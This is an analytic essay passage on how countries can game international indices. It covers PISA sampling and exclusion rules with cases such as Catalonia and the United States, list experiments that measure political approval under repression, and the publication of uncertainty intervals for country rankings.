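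In Uzbekistan, a list of the schools chosen for PISA 2025 circulated on social networks. The Uzbek education news site xalqtaliminfo.uz counted 233 institutions on it, including 17 presidential and specialised schools. A public list makes it easier for local officials to concentrate help on those schools, though the leak does not show that any did. *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*, by the OECD's education director, Andreas Schleicher, names Uzbekistan among the countries that improved in science in 2025. Coaching could explain the improvement, but so could better teaching. Results from TIMSS or national exams would help distinguish the two, because pupils who had learned more science should do better on those as well.

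Coaching does not reliably produce a higher score. According to an investigation reported by Ynetnews, officials in Israel's education ministry organised focused preparation to influence the 2025 results. Israel's scores still fell by 38 points in reading, 25 in maths and 23 in science. War had disrupted schooling since 2023, and the scores might have fallen further without the preparation, so the case does not show how much coaching helps. But it is the clearest recent allegation that officials intended to influence a country's result.

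### Who chooses the pupils

Keeping the questions secret does not stop a country from raising its score by testing only its best pupils. PISA therefore does not leave the choice of schools to the ministry. Its sampling contractor normally draws at least 150 schools from a national list, and a school's chance of selection rises with its number of 15-year-olds. The National Centre then uses the contractor's software to pick about 42 pupils at random in each school. A country can draw its own sample, but it must give the contractor the data needed to check it.

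When a sampled school refuses to take part, a ministry could try to fill the gap with a favourite school, so the contractor names two replacements in advance. These are the schools next to the original on the sampling list, which the contractor has sorted by features such as region and type of school, so they tend to resemble the original in those features. A replacement may still be a better school, because a head teacher who is struggling to staff lessons has more reason to refuse.

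The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) gives the minimum participation rates. At least 85 percent of the schools first chosen should take part. If between 65 and 85 percent do, a country can make up the difference with replacements. Within the participating schools, at least 80 percent of the chosen pupils must sit the test, and schools may not replace absent pupils. PISA discards a school's results if fewer than a third of its chosen pupils turn up. The OECD introduced this minimum because it feared that National Centres would sign up schools that made no real effort to get pupils to attend.

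A country may also exclude pupils who cannot reasonably take the test, up to 5 percent of the target population. The allowed reasons include severe disability and less than a year of teaching in the test language. A country may not exclude pupils just for poor marks or bad behaviour.

Each of these limits sounds strict, but together they allow a lot of pupils to go missing. A country that just meets all three tests about 65 percent of its target population:

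0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.65

If only 65 percent of the first-choice schools take part, about half of the pupils the original sample was meant to represent are missing (0.95 × 0.65 × 0.80 ≈ 0.49), even if replacement schools fill the gap. PISA gives some pupils' results more weight to compensate, but this cannot remove the bias if the absent pupils were weaker in ways that the records don't show.

The education researcher John Jerrim estimated that the United Kingdom's 2018 results missed roughly 40 percent of the target population, counting exclusions, refusals and absences. He argued that low achievers were probably under-represented. If the missing pupils would have scored 20 points less than the others, the published average was about 8 points too high. Jerrim and colleagues found a similar problem in Canada, where the 2015 sample represented only about half of all 15-year-olds, a far smaller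 share than in many other high-scoring countries. Neither study showed that a government had arranged this. Schools and pupils in both countries can decline, and they have little reason to take part in a test that has no consequences for them.

### Almost a quarter of the sample

Exclusions are the easiest part of the sample to abuse. The contractor controls which schools enter the sample, but staff inside the school judge whether a pupil is able to take part. The effect on the score is easy to calculate:

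inflation = share excluded × (average of tested pupils − average excluded pupils would have got)

If excluded pupils would have scored 80 points less than the rest, leaving out 5 percent of pupils raises a country's average score by 4 points, and leaving out 23 percent raises it by more than 18.

Catalonia left out 23 percent of its PISA sample in 2025, or 591 of 2,545 pupils, according to Ara's *The alteration of the PISA sample in Catalonia* (2026). Six of them had a physical disability and 92 did not know the language well enough. The other 493 were classed as having a cognitive, emotional or behavioural disability, the category that depends most on staff's judgement.

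The Catalan education department said in July 2026 that Catalonia's PISA results would not be comparable with other places or earlier years. It blamed a "technical incident" and opened proceedings to investigate, as Catalan News' *Incident in PISA tests mean Catalan results not comparable* (2026) reports. Nobody has shown that the department meant to raise the score, but the invalid figures, published with the rest in September, put Catalonia above the Spanish and OECD averages and showed gains in all three subjects since 2022, according to Catalan News' *PISA tests* (2026).

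*PISA technical error or human error*, an opinion article in the same newspaper, Ara, argues that the OECD and Spain's education ministry had the initial list and could easily have noticed the exclusions. If that is right, the remedy is simple, because National Centres already record a reason for every excluded pupil. The contractor could require a running total before testing begins and stop any region that passes 5 percent. The pupils could then still sit the test, whereas after testing the producer can only decide what to do with a bad sample.

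Smaller breaches are common. By Ara's count, sixteen countries excluded more than 5 percent of their pupils in 2022. Apart from Ukraine, which was at war, Denmark had the highest rate, at about 11 percent. More Danish pupils had a diagnosis of dyslexia, and the test did not work with their electronic reading aids. In Latvia, many pupils were studying remotely. The reasons for Sweden's rate of 7.4 percent could not be established.

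Sweden had already excluded about 11 percent of pupils in 2018, when its scores rose. The OECD accepted the explanation that many of these pupils were recent immigrants who did not yet know Swedish. Sweden's National Audit Office later found that the checks on the exclusions had been inadequate, though this is not evidence of a plan to improve the results.

### When a broken rule has consequences

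A group made up of PISA's technical advisers and its sampling referee reviews every country's data before publication. The OECD's *Reader's Guide* says that it assessed the 2025 data in February 2026. The group considers all the standards together and makes allowance for events such as strikes and pandemics, so missing one threshold does not automatically disqualify a country. Its decisions, and those of its predecessors, have varied a good deal:

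| Case | Problem | What happened to the results |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina 2015 | School list probably incomplete outside the city of Buenos Aires | Only the city's results treated as comparable |
| Kazakhstan 2015 | National markers too generous on open questions | Treated as not comparable |
| Malaysia 2015 | About half of first-choice schools took part | Treated as not comparable |
| Sweden 2018 | About 11% excluded | Accepted |
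| Viet Nam 2018 | Answers did not fit the scoring model | Left out of the rankings |
| Denmark 2022 | About 11% excluded | Published with a note |
| Scotland 2025 | 7.9% excluded | Accepted |
| United States 2025 | Too few schools responded | Published with a warning |
| Catalonia 2025 | 23% excluded | Published as not comparable |

Nobody proved an intention to cheat in any of these cases. The group doesn't need such proof to act, which is a strength of the system, because a biased sample misleads readers whatever the motive and a producer that had to prove intent could rarely act. Kazakhstan's case also shows a weakness that neither secret questions nor sampling rules address. National staff mark the open questions, so generous marking can raise a country's score even when the sample is perfectly drawn and the students have never seen the questions. The obvious defence is to have markers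 in another country check a sample of the answers.

The 5 percent limit on exclusions seems to work more as a trigger for review than as a limit. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* reports that around a quarter of the participants reviewed for 2025 exceeded it. The adjudicators judged Scotland's results fit for comparison but noted that it needed to exclude fewer pupils in future. The OECD's *Important note regarding countries participating in PISA 2025* attaches a warning to only six countries for missing one or more sampling standards: Albania, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and the United States. Most of the participants that exceeded the exclusion limit therefore received no such warning.

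Chalkbeat's *U.S. moves up in PISA test score rankings* (2026) reports that the OECD warned it could not rule out bias in the American results or say in which direction the bias was likely to run. Only Albania received a comparable warning. The United States nevertheless remained in the rankings and moved up.

The United States had also fallen short in 2022, when only about half of its first-choice schools took part. Malaysia had lost its place in 2015 with roughly the same share. Only 4,552 American pupils took the main test, below the standard minimum of 6,300. According to the NCES notes, data from fewer than 65 percent of the original schools should not enter the international database, but the OECD published the American results with a caution. The two cases were not identical. American rules require a study of whether the missing schools differed from those that took part, which can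 give adjudicators a reason to keep the data. But readers cannot easily tell whether the evidence justified the different outcomes.

OECD members have some influence over the organisation that scores them, much as World Bank members did over Doing Business. The 38 OECD countries, with Brazil and Thailand, set PISA's policy through its governing board. In the table, all the national results the OECD set aside from 2015 and 2018 came from countries outside the OECD, while Sweden, Denmark and the United States are members. This pattern does not prove favouritism, because the breaches were of different kinds and the table is not a random sample. Fixed penalties, announced before the test, would leave less room for suspicion. For example, the OECD could leave out of the main table any country where fewer than 65 percent of first-choice schools took part, unless it had published an analysis of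 the missing schools using national exam results.

Similar doubts followed the 2025 results for England. The United Kingdom was among the ten highest performers and did not appear on the OECD's list of warnings. But Shipton (2026), in *Were English pupils' scores artificially inflated in international PISA tests?*, reported doubts about whether English teenagers were really so far ahead of Welsh ones. Researchers can check because nearly all pupils in England take national exams at 16, so the results of those who sat PISA can be compared with the results of those whom schools excluded or who stayed away.

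A country can also choose a favourable sample without breaking any rule. In 2025 China entered only Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, four of its richer areas, and they were among the top performers in all three subjects. The OECD names all four, but a newspaper that shortens the label to "China" misleads readers in the same way Doing Business's one-city figures did.

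## Measuring opinion where honest answers are dangerous

In some countries, citizens might get into trouble for telling a pollster what they really think of the president. An index that counts survey answers about trust in government or approval of its leaders can therefore rise because people are afraid to answer honestly. PISA does not have this problem, since pupils are not punished for answering its questions correctly.

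Preference falsification, a term from the economist Timur Kuran, means misstating your preference because an honest answer could harm you. Suppose 55 percent of people approve of their president, and 40 percent of the rest tell pollsters they do too. Surveyed approval is then 55 + 0.4 × 45 = 73 percent. Then the government jails some critics. True approval falls to 50 percent, but 70 percent of those who disapprove now lie about it, so surveyed approval rises to 50 + 0.7 × 50 = 85 percent. The score has risen 12 points even though true approval has fallen 5. Most governments that jail critics are not trying to game an index, but the score still misleads its readers.

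Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that survey respondents misreport only if they have a particular person or body in mind, think it could learn their answer, know which answer it prefers, and expect to suffer for giving another. A question about the president of a police state plausibly meets all four conditions, while one about how long a building permit took usually does not.

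### How a list experiment works

In a list experiment, people report how many items on a list apply to them, never which ones. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, describe one that they ran in Russia in January 2015 with about 1,600 respondents. They divided the sample into two groups at random. The control group saw the names of three politicians (Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov) and said how many of them they supported. The other group saw the same three names plus Vladimir Putin. The control group averaged 1.11 and the group with Putin on its list averaged 1.92:

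support for Putin = 1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81, or 81 percent

Someone who answers "two" has not revealed whether Putin is one of them. Because the lists were assigned at random, the two groups should like the other three politicians equally on average, so the difference between their average answers should come from Putin's inclusion on one list.

The subtraction is valid only if people count the sensitive item truthfully and if adding it does not change how they answer about the others. If Putin's name made the other three look feeble, so that people counted 0.1 fewer of them on average, the estimate would be 10 percentage points too low.

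The second assumption is most doubtful for people at either end of the scale. If a respondent supports none of the four politicians, the honest answer is "zero", which reveals that he or she does not support Putin. If such people say "one" to be safe, the estimate of Putin's support is too high. This floor effect adds 5 points if a tenth of the group belongs at zero and half of them say "one". A ceiling effect is the same problem at the top, where a respondent to whom every item applies has to admit to the sensitive one. Researchers try to avoid both effects by choosing the other items so that most people agree with at least one and few agree with all. Floor effects were a clear concern in Russia, where most politicians are unpopular, but Frye and colleagues found little sign that they had distorted the results.

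### The price in precision

The other items hide each person's answer, but they also add noise. Blair and colleagues give the variance of the estimate when half the sample sees each list:

(standard error)² = [p(1 − p) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1)

Here p is the true share of people to whom the sensitive item applies, and N is the sample size. V is the variance of the number of other items people count, and C is the covariance between that number and the sensitive item. In past experiments V has averaged 0.75 and C 0.025. With 2,000 respondents and a true share of one half, the sum in brackets is 0.25 + 3 + 0.1 = 3.35, of which 3 comes from variation in how many of the other items people count, which the researcher is not trying to measure. Dividing by 1,999 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.1 percentage points, or a margin of error of 8 points either way.

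A direct question to the same 2,000 people has a standard error of 1.1 points. A list experiment would need about 28,000 respondents to match that. Comparisons between list experiments are even less precise because they combine the errors of both estimates. With 2,000 respondents in each survey, the estimates for two countries, or for two years in one country, would have to differ by more than 11 points before we could be reasonably confident that the difference was real.

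In a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election, this noise produced an impossible result. By the counts that Blair and colleagues reproduce, about 24 percent of people had voted for a party or politician because of money they received from one, but only about 20 percent had received any such money.

A double list experiment, in which everyone answers two lists and only one includes the sensitive item, roughly halves the variance. This reduces the margin of error for 2,000 people from 8 points to about 6.

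### Putin and Castro

In the 2015 surveys, four list experiments put Putin's support at 79 to 81 percent, while direct questions put it at 86 to 88 percent. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Is Putin’s popularity real?* that his ratings largely reflected what Russians thought.

They repeated the exercise with the same polling organisation, the Levada Center, between November 2020 and June 2022. This time the list estimates of Putin's support were between 9 and 23 points below the direct answers. Since 2015, the security services had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the police had arrested him on his return and detained many people who protested. The gap might mean that Russians had become more afraid and that 10 to 20 percent of them were now pretending to support the president, but it doesn't prove this.

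However, the researchers also ran placebo tests with figures Russians had no obvious reason to lie about. In 2015, the list estimate of support for Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, was 9 points below the direct estimate, a gap at least as large as most of those for Putin. The results of the later placebo tests were much worse. The table shows the percentages supporting each figure. Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union until 1982, and Pavel Grudinin is a businessman who ran for president for the Communist Party.

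| Figure | Date | Direct question | List | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | January 2015 | 86 | 79–81 | 5–7 |
| Castro | 2015 | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| Putin | March 2021 | 63 | 40–44 | 19–23 |
| Castro | March 2021 | 56 | 34 | 22 |
| Navalny | March 2021 | 22 | 23 | −1 |
| Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61 | 39 | 22 |
| Grudinin | June 2021 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Putin | June 2022 | 84 | 63 | 21 |
| Castro | June 2022 | 54 | 40 | 14 |

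The likely cause is artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount that gets stronger as the list gets longer. Suppose people support an average of 1.2 of three politicians, and 60 percent also support Castro. A list that adds Castro should then average 1.8. If people overlook 5 percent of the names they support on the short list and 10 percent on the long one, the averages fall to 1.14 and 1.62. The difference between them puts Castro's support at 48 percent instead of 60, even though nobody lied.

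A gap for Putin is therefore evidence of fear only if it is clearly larger than the gap for a harmless figure. In June 2022 Putin's gap was 7 points larger than Castro's. If the two gaps are independent, their published margins of error give a margin of about 12 points for the difference, so the true amount of falsification could have been anywhere from zero to nearly 20 points. In the same survey, the researchers also tried lists of everyday statements, such as being satisfied with one's income, instead of politicians. Those lists gave no evidence of fear, since the gap was 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

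Frye and colleagues think, on balance, that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested, though they are not sure. Otherwise, Russians must have hidden their true opinions of Castro and Brezhnev about as much as their opinion of Putin, yet been candid about Navalny, who was under arrest, which is hard to believe. But the Navalny result is also a problem for their own interpretation. If the lists undercounted support for everyone, his real support must have been well above the 20 percent or so that direct questions found. In a 2022 memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, they allowed for a third possibility, that the undercount differs from one politician to the next, in which case their experiments could not establish anyone's popularity.

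The placebos remove the evidence that Russians' approval was insincere, but they do not prove that it was sincere. The researchers write that without the placebos they might have made "very strong – and potentially very wrong – claims".

### Larger gaps in China

List experiments in China have found some of the largest gaps anywhere between direct answers and list estimates. In two online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 respondents, around 94 percent said directly that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, while the list estimates were between 65 and 70 percent. More than 85 percent agreed directly that China's system of government is best, compared with just over half in the list estimates. When asked directly, 8 percent of those unwilling to protest gave fear as the reason, but the list experiments estimated that fear kept nearly 40 percent of respondents from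 protesting.

Undercounting could explain part of the drop in support but not the rise in fear, because it lowers every estimate. Careless answering could both lower support and raise fear. Someone who picks a number at random averages 1.5 on a three-item list and 2 on a four-item list, a difference of 0.5, so random answers pull every estimate towards 50 percent. But about six in ten respondents would have had to answer at random to lower support for Xi from 94 percent to 67, and leaving out inattentive respondents made little difference to the results. The Chinese surveys are therefore better evidence of fear than the Russian ones, although a placebo list would have made them stronger. They may even understate that fear, since people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list either.

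Other Chinese experiments disagree about the size of the gap. A face-to-face national survey in 2012–13 found a gap of only about 4 points in distrust of the central government. Some interviewers in China have noticed respondents counting list items on their fingers, which can reveal which items they agree with. Two other online experiments found gaps of 25 and 28 points. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang 2023) replicated earlier results, with gaps of about 5 to 14 points, and confirmed that a majority trusts the central government, even though people overstate their trust. The samples, questions and years all differed, so nobody can tell how much of the spread comes from changes in fear and how much from the method.

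### Averages and known truths

Blair and colleagues gathered 264 list experiments on sensitive subjects and compared each with a direct question. In the 21 experiments on support for authoritarian regimes and their leaders, direct questions gave figures 14.2 points higher on average than the lists did. The *Errata* to the article put the likely gap in a typical new setting between 4.5 and 23.9 points, a range that should cover only half of cases. In 13 experiments on criticism of such regimes or support for their opponents, direct questions gave figures about 8 points lower than the lists did.

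Artificial deflation would widen the first gap and narrow the second. If lying (b) and deflation (d) each had the same effect in both sets of experiments, then b + d = 14 and b − d = 8, so lying would account for 11 points and deflation for 3. This estimate is crude because the two sets cover different countries and questions, but it suggests that the average gap is mostly real, though the gap in any one country may not be.

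A better test is to use the method where researchers already know the true answer. In 2011 Mississippi voted on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, surveyed people who had voted in that election in 19 counties, where 65.3 percent of the votes on the amendment were "no". Of those who gave a yes or no answer to a direct question, only about 40 percent said they had voted "no". The simple list estimate was barely better, at 43.8 percent, plus or minus 13 points. A more elaborate statistical model came somewhat closer but still missed by about 15 points. The data also failed a test of the method's assumptions, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

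Checking answers against each person's own records is a stricter test still. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) know of only two studies that have done this for list experiments, one on tax evasion by Ugandan firms and one on voter turnout. In both, the list was less accurate than the direct question. When asked directly, 85 percent of the Ugandan firms that evaded tax denied it, but the list produced more false admissions, apparently because people misunderstood the task. Neither study involved a question about a dictator. People have more to fear from answering such questions, and no records exist to check their answers against.

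### Coins and endorsements

Randomised response uses a coin toss to conceal individual answers. In Mississippi, respondents tossed a coin in private and answered "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted for the amendment, and "no" otherwise. Of those who answered, 68.5 percent said "yes". Heads should account for 50 points of that, leaving 18.5 points from the half who got tails. An estimated 37 percent (18.5 / 50) had therefore voted for the amendment and 63 percent against it, close to the official 65.3 percent against.

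That result may be partly luck. On a practice toss, 65 percent of those willing to say reported heads, so some people may never have tossed the coin. Allowing for this cuts the estimate of the "no" vote to 55 percent. Bursztyn and colleagues found that randomised response has performed poorly in many studies that checked it against records, and that a few of its estimated shares were negative, which is impossible. It also seems badly suited to a police state. A loyal citizen who tosses heads has to tell a stranger "yes" when the question is "do you oppose the president?", and changing the question to "do you support the president?" exposes anyone who answers "no".

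In an endorsement experiment, two randomly assigned groups rate the same person or policy, but only one group is first told who or what is linked to it. In Mississippi, both groups rated the governor, and one heard beforehand that he had campaigned for the amendment. A lower rating in that group suggests opposition to the amendment. No individual's answer reveals a vote, and hardly anyone refused to reply. But researchers need a model to convert rating differences into percentages, and the standard errors in Mississippi were about twice those of randomised response. Under a dictator, hearing that the leader backs a policy may simply prompt people to show loyalty.

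Surveys can also protect people without adding noise, for instance by letting them mark a secret ballot or hear the questions through headphones. Blair and colleagues note that these methods hide the answers from the interviewer and the neighbours. They may not hide the answers from a state that later obtains the files.

### Occasional audits or annual scores

If an index producer replaced direct questions with list experiments every year, the scores would be close to useless for comparing countries. With 1,000 respondents per country, each estimate would have a margin of error of about 11 points. Larger samples would reduce the noise but not the deflation, which varies. The gap for Castro in Russia went from 9 points to 22 and then to 14, though chance could explain the last change. Frye and colleagues also cite a Russian experiment with online samples in which the list overstated support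 for Putin. A producer therefore cannot apply a standard correction, and a country could rise in the index because its pollster had switched from paper to tablets.

There is a serious argument that producers should stop using direct questions in repressive countries altogether, because a noisy estimate can be closer to the truth than a precise but biased one. According to the *Errata*, a list experiment with 1,000 people beats a direct question once the bias from lying exceeds 5.6 points, and the average for authoritarian regimes is more than twice that. But this calculation assumes that the list itself is unbiased, and Castro's 22 points in 2021 were more than the average amount of lying that the method is supposed to remove.

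In *Why the Discussion of Putin's Support Has Lost Its Meaning*, the sociologist Grigory Yudin argues that most Russians have no political opinion to conceal, because it is safer and easier not to have one. In his view, they hear a question about the president as a test of loyalty and give the ritual reply. He also thinks that counting statements, as a list experiment requires, is too hard for people interrupted at home by an interviewer at the door. If he is right that most people have no opinion, a list experiment cannot uncover a hidden one, and neither direct nor indirect questions measure what an index is meant to capture. This is a strong objection to using approval ratings to measure how well a country is governed. It is weaker against questions about experience, such as whether an official asked for a bribe, which people can answer without having political views.

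An occasional audit would need less precision. Every few years, the producer could put a direct question, a double list experiment and a placebo list to a larger sample, and check only whether the gap between direct and list estimates is bigger for the ruler than for someone harmless. With 4,000 respondents and a double list for each figure, that comparison would have a margin of error of about 6 points. This is too coarse to rank countries, but it would usually detect falsification as large as the 14-point average. If the audit found a clearly bigger gap for the ruler, the producer could flag the direct answers or leave them out of the score. It should not use the gap to correct the score, because the estimate is so uncertain.

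Even a well-run audit would miss people who refuse to be interviewed. Only 43 to 54 percent of those approached for the later Russian surveys cooperated. If critics are more likely to refuse, both the direct and the list estimates of approval will be too high, and comparing them will not reveal the error. Governments can also block the audit, as they can block a household survey. China bans certain survey topics, and a firm that asks about them can lose its licence. If a country forbids the audit, its approval figures should carry no weight in the index.

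## Publishing uncertainty instead of ranks

If a producer ranked countries by list experiments with a margin of error of 11 points, much of the order would be due to chance, and readers could not tell how much. Better data have smaller errors, but the same problem arises wherever countries' scores are close. One remedy is to publish the uncertainty alongside the scores or instead of the ranks. This might also make an index harder to game, if governments lose interest in ranks that the data cannot support.

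### Scores, ranks and their intervals

A score estimates a country's level on the index's scale, and a rank is the country's position among all the scores. An uncertainty interval for a score is a range that probably contains the true score, given the data and the model. An uncertainty interval for a rank is the range of places the country might truly hold. It depends on the errors in every country's score, because a country's rank depends on how its score compares with all the others.

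In this invented index, every score has a standard error of 1.5 points, or a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

| Country | Score | Interval for the score | Rank | Interval for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72.0 | 69.0–75.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 61.2 | 58.2–64.2 | 2 | 2–7 |
| C | 61.0 | 58.0–64.0 | 3 | 2–7 |
| D | 60.8 | 57.8–63.8 | 4 | 2–7 |
| E | 60.6 | 57.6–63.6 | 5 | 2–7 |
| F | 60.5 | 57.5–63.5 | 6 | 2–7 |
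| G | 60.3 | 57.3–63.3 | 7 | 2–7 |
| H | 49.0 | 46.0–52.0 | 8 | 8 |

If G gains one point, it climbs from 7th to 2nd. Its interval for the rank is still 2 to 7, because the data do not show that any of the six middle countries is ahead of another. G would then need more than ten additional points to reach 1st. A minister who cares only about rank therefore has a strong reason to seek one easy point and almost no reason to seek a second.

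Two countries' scores can differ even when their intervals overlap, though readers often treat such countries as equal. If two countries score 60 and 65, each with a margin of error of 3 points, their intervals overlap. But the margin of error for the difference is only about 4 points, so the 5-point gap is probably real.

### Where the intervals come from

V-Dem's model gives each country a range that has a 68 percent probability of containing the true value. Coppedge and colleagues explain that the range widens when experts disagree or when few have rated a case. A 95 percent interval, which is more common in statistics, would be about twice as wide. If two countries are truly equal and their scores equally uncertain, their 68 percent intervals will fail to overlap about 16 percent of the time. V-Dem's 182 countries make 16,471 pairs, so even if all the countries were equally democratic,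 about 2,600 pairs would seem to differ.

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators combine 35 existing surveys and expert assessments. They score more than 200 economies on six subjects, such as the rule of law and control of corruption. The model behind them treats each source as a noisy reading of the same true level. In a simple version, where true levels have a standard deviation of 1 and a country has n sources, each with an independent error of typical size s:

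standard error = 1 / √(1 + n/s²)

If s is 0.6, a country with four sources has a standard error of 0.29, and a country with nine has 0.20.

The Bank revised the method in December 2025. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, explain that it kept this type of model but now lets the world average change from year to year. It also added a scale from 0 to 100, anchored to fixed benchmark countries, and recalculated every score back to 1996. A country can now see whether it has improved in absolute terms, not only relative to the rest of the world. The Bank still declines to combine the six subjects into one score. Many sources feed several subjects, so the errors in the six scores are correlated and nobody could state a reliable margin of error for the total.

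PISA's standard errors mostly reflect chance in which pupils were sampled, and for maths in 2018 they were typically 2 to 3 points. The OECD also uses resampling to estimate a range of possible ranks for each country, which it publishes. A computer draws a new score for each country from the range around its published score, ranks the countries, and repeats this many times. A country's range of ranks covers most of those it received.

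None of these methods can detect an error that pushes all the data the same way. If most of a country's V-Dem coders collude, their agreement can make the interval narrower. According to Transparency International's *Short Methodology Note*, the standard error in the Corruption Perceptions Index reflects how much a country's sources differ, so three sources that all repeat the same mistake would produce a very small one. In PISA, the pupils missing from the United Kingdom's 2018 sample could have inflated the published average by about 8 points, roughly three times a typical standard error. Testing more pupils in the same schools would have narrowed the interval without correcting any bias in the average. Intervals don't reveal pressure on staff either. If Doing Business had published them in 2017, China's would have moved up with its altered score.

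### How far a rank can be trusted

Statisticians were criticising league tables long before most of these indices existed. In 1996 Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter, writing about schools and hospitals, proposed using resampling to show how uncertain each institution's rank was. In 2012 Bjørn Høyland, Karl Moene and Fredrik Willumsen extended the criticism to international indices, including Doing Business, arguing that rankings emphasise differences between countries that are often too small to mean much.

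*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) shows that resampling can fail when true scores are close together, which is when readers most need it. Suppose 100 countries have nearly identical true scores, with one very slightly ahead. Their published scores then differ almost entirely by chance, and resampling adds more random variation. The country that is truly first will usually have a middling published score, so resampling will rarely rank it first. By a rough calculation, its 95 percent range of ranks would include 1st place only about one time in ten.

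Mogstad and colleagues avoid this by working with differences between countries. They compare a country with each of the others, using intervals wide enough that all the comparisons hold at once with 95 percent probability. If a countries are clearly better, b are clearly worse, and there are p in all:

interval for the rank = a + 1 to p − b

In the invented table, one country is clearly better than country D and one is clearly worse, so D's rank interval runs from 2 to 7. A reader interested in one country needs only the comparisons that involve it. If the producer wants all the intervals in the table to be right at the same time, it has to allow for every pair of countries, which usually makes the intervals wider.

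They applied the stricter version to the 2018 PISA reading results for 36 OECD countries:

| Country | Score | Rank | 95% interval for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 523 | 1 | 1–6 |
| Canada | 520 | 2 | 1–7 |
| Korea | 514 | 5 | 1–12 |
| Chile | 452 | 34 | 32–34 |
| Mexico | 420 | 35 | 35–36 |
| Colombia | 412 | 36 | 35–36 |

Mogstad and colleagues conclude that the ranking is fairly informative, especially at the top and bottom. Only seven countries could have been among the best three. The middle of the table is much less certain. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024), a guide to software for these calculations, analyses the maths results from the same year. The United Kingdom came 13th of 37, but its true place could have been anywhere from 7th to 23rd, so a rise or fall of five places would have been weak evidence of a real change. Germany's interval, from the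 stricter version of the calculation, ran from 7th to 24th.

PISA is also a favourable case because it tests thousands of pupils in each country. The same researchers examined a Seattle-area housing programme that helped poor families move to neighbourhoods ranked in the top third for children's later incomes. There was far less data for each neighbourhood. All but two of the 397 neighbourhoods could have belonged in the top third, according to the Becker Friedman Institute brief *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility Across Neighborhoods* (2022). If an index relies on five experts per question, its ranks may be closer in uncertainty to Seattle's than to PISA's. Five experts are also too few for the method's 95 percent guarantee, which holds only approximately and in large samples. Judging by its title, the 2025 paper *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* addresses that problem.

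### Would intervals stop governments chasing ranks?

The argument for publishing uncertainty intervals is that governments pursue higher ranks because voters and investors reward them, yet most of the places a government can easily gain fall within the margin of error. Intervals would make this obvious, so audiences would stop rewarding small moves, and governments would turn to reforms large enough to move their scores beyond that margin.

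There is good evidence that governments want higher ranks. Besides the targets that Putin and Modi set, Doshi and colleagues report that Indonesia's president wanted to move from 109th to 40th in Doing Business, and that Georgia planned to climb from 100th to the top 20 in two years. Serbia's prime minister said a place in the top 30 would attract investors. In an experiment with members of the Indian public, the researchers told everyone that India ranked 130th but varied the rank they gave for China. Hearing that China ranked high made people attach more importance to India's rank, so part of a rank's influence seems to come from rivalry.

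But their experiment with American investors compared a country ranked 30th with one ranked 130th. Publishing uncertainty intervals would not erase a gap of a hundred places. It would cast doubt on a gap of five, but the experiment does not show that investors care about gaps that small.

Easy gains are mostly noise in surveys and expert ratings for countries in the middle of a table, but this is much less true of rule indicators. When a government cuts a legal deadline from 30 days to 5, it is almost certain what the new law requires, so the indicator's interval is narrow and the improvement is larger than the margin of error. That margin doesn't measure whether anyone follows the law. Publishing intervals would also do little to stop a government from copying a whole list of model laws and overtaking 30 countries at once.

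The weakest assumption is that audiences will take the uncertainty into account. A journalist can leave the interval out of the headline, and a minister can quote its more flattering end. Even if the producer withholds ranks, anyone can sort the scores, as governments and newspapers did with B-READY. Publishing only broad groups would prevent this, but it would make small gains near a boundary very valuable, because a country just below one could move up a whole group by gaining a tenth of a point.

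Publishing intervals could give governments a new reason to obstruct data collection. The World Bank acknowledges that losing sources makes its governance estimates less precise. A badly governed country that keeps pollsters out would therefore widen its own interval, perhaps until nobody could say with confidence that it was worse governed than its neighbours. An index producer can discourage this by stating why an interval is wide and marking a country down when its government has blocked a source.

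Experience with published intervals is not encouraging. PISA publishes ranges of ranks, but Mogstad and colleagues note that several governments have set national targets for their rank. The Worldwide Governance Indicators come with margins of error, and Kaufmann and Kraay, who helped create the indicators, have published guidance on using the margins to compare countries and years. Even so, the three big credit rating agencies rely heavily on the indicators, according to a white paper from UNSW (2025), an Australian university. The white paper also says that the World Bank warned in November 2024 against using them for credit assessments. It promotes a rival index, so its criticism may be one-sided.

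In these cases, people made important decisions with an index despite its margins of error, but the margins may still have had some effect. Without them, rating agencies and ministers might have relied on small differences even more. To test this on investors, researchers could repeat the investor experiment with ranks of 30 and 40 and show half of the participants overlapping intervals. If the difference in willingness to invest were smaller in that half, the intervals would have worked on that audience. To test governments, a producer could add intervals to a random half of its topics and see whether small, cosmetic reforms became less common there. Intervals are worth publishing for accuracy alone, but the idea that they reduce gaming is plausible but untested.

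### The case for ranks

Ranks get attention, and an index that nobody notices cannot prompt reform. World Bank staff made this argument in a 2005 paper that Doshi and colleagues quote: "As in sports, once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." Within a year of the first Doing Business rankings, leaders of countries including Algeria, Burkina Faso, Malawi and Mali had reportedly asked the Bank how to improve their standings. Between 2010 and 2017, online media mentioned the index more often than seven competing indices combined.

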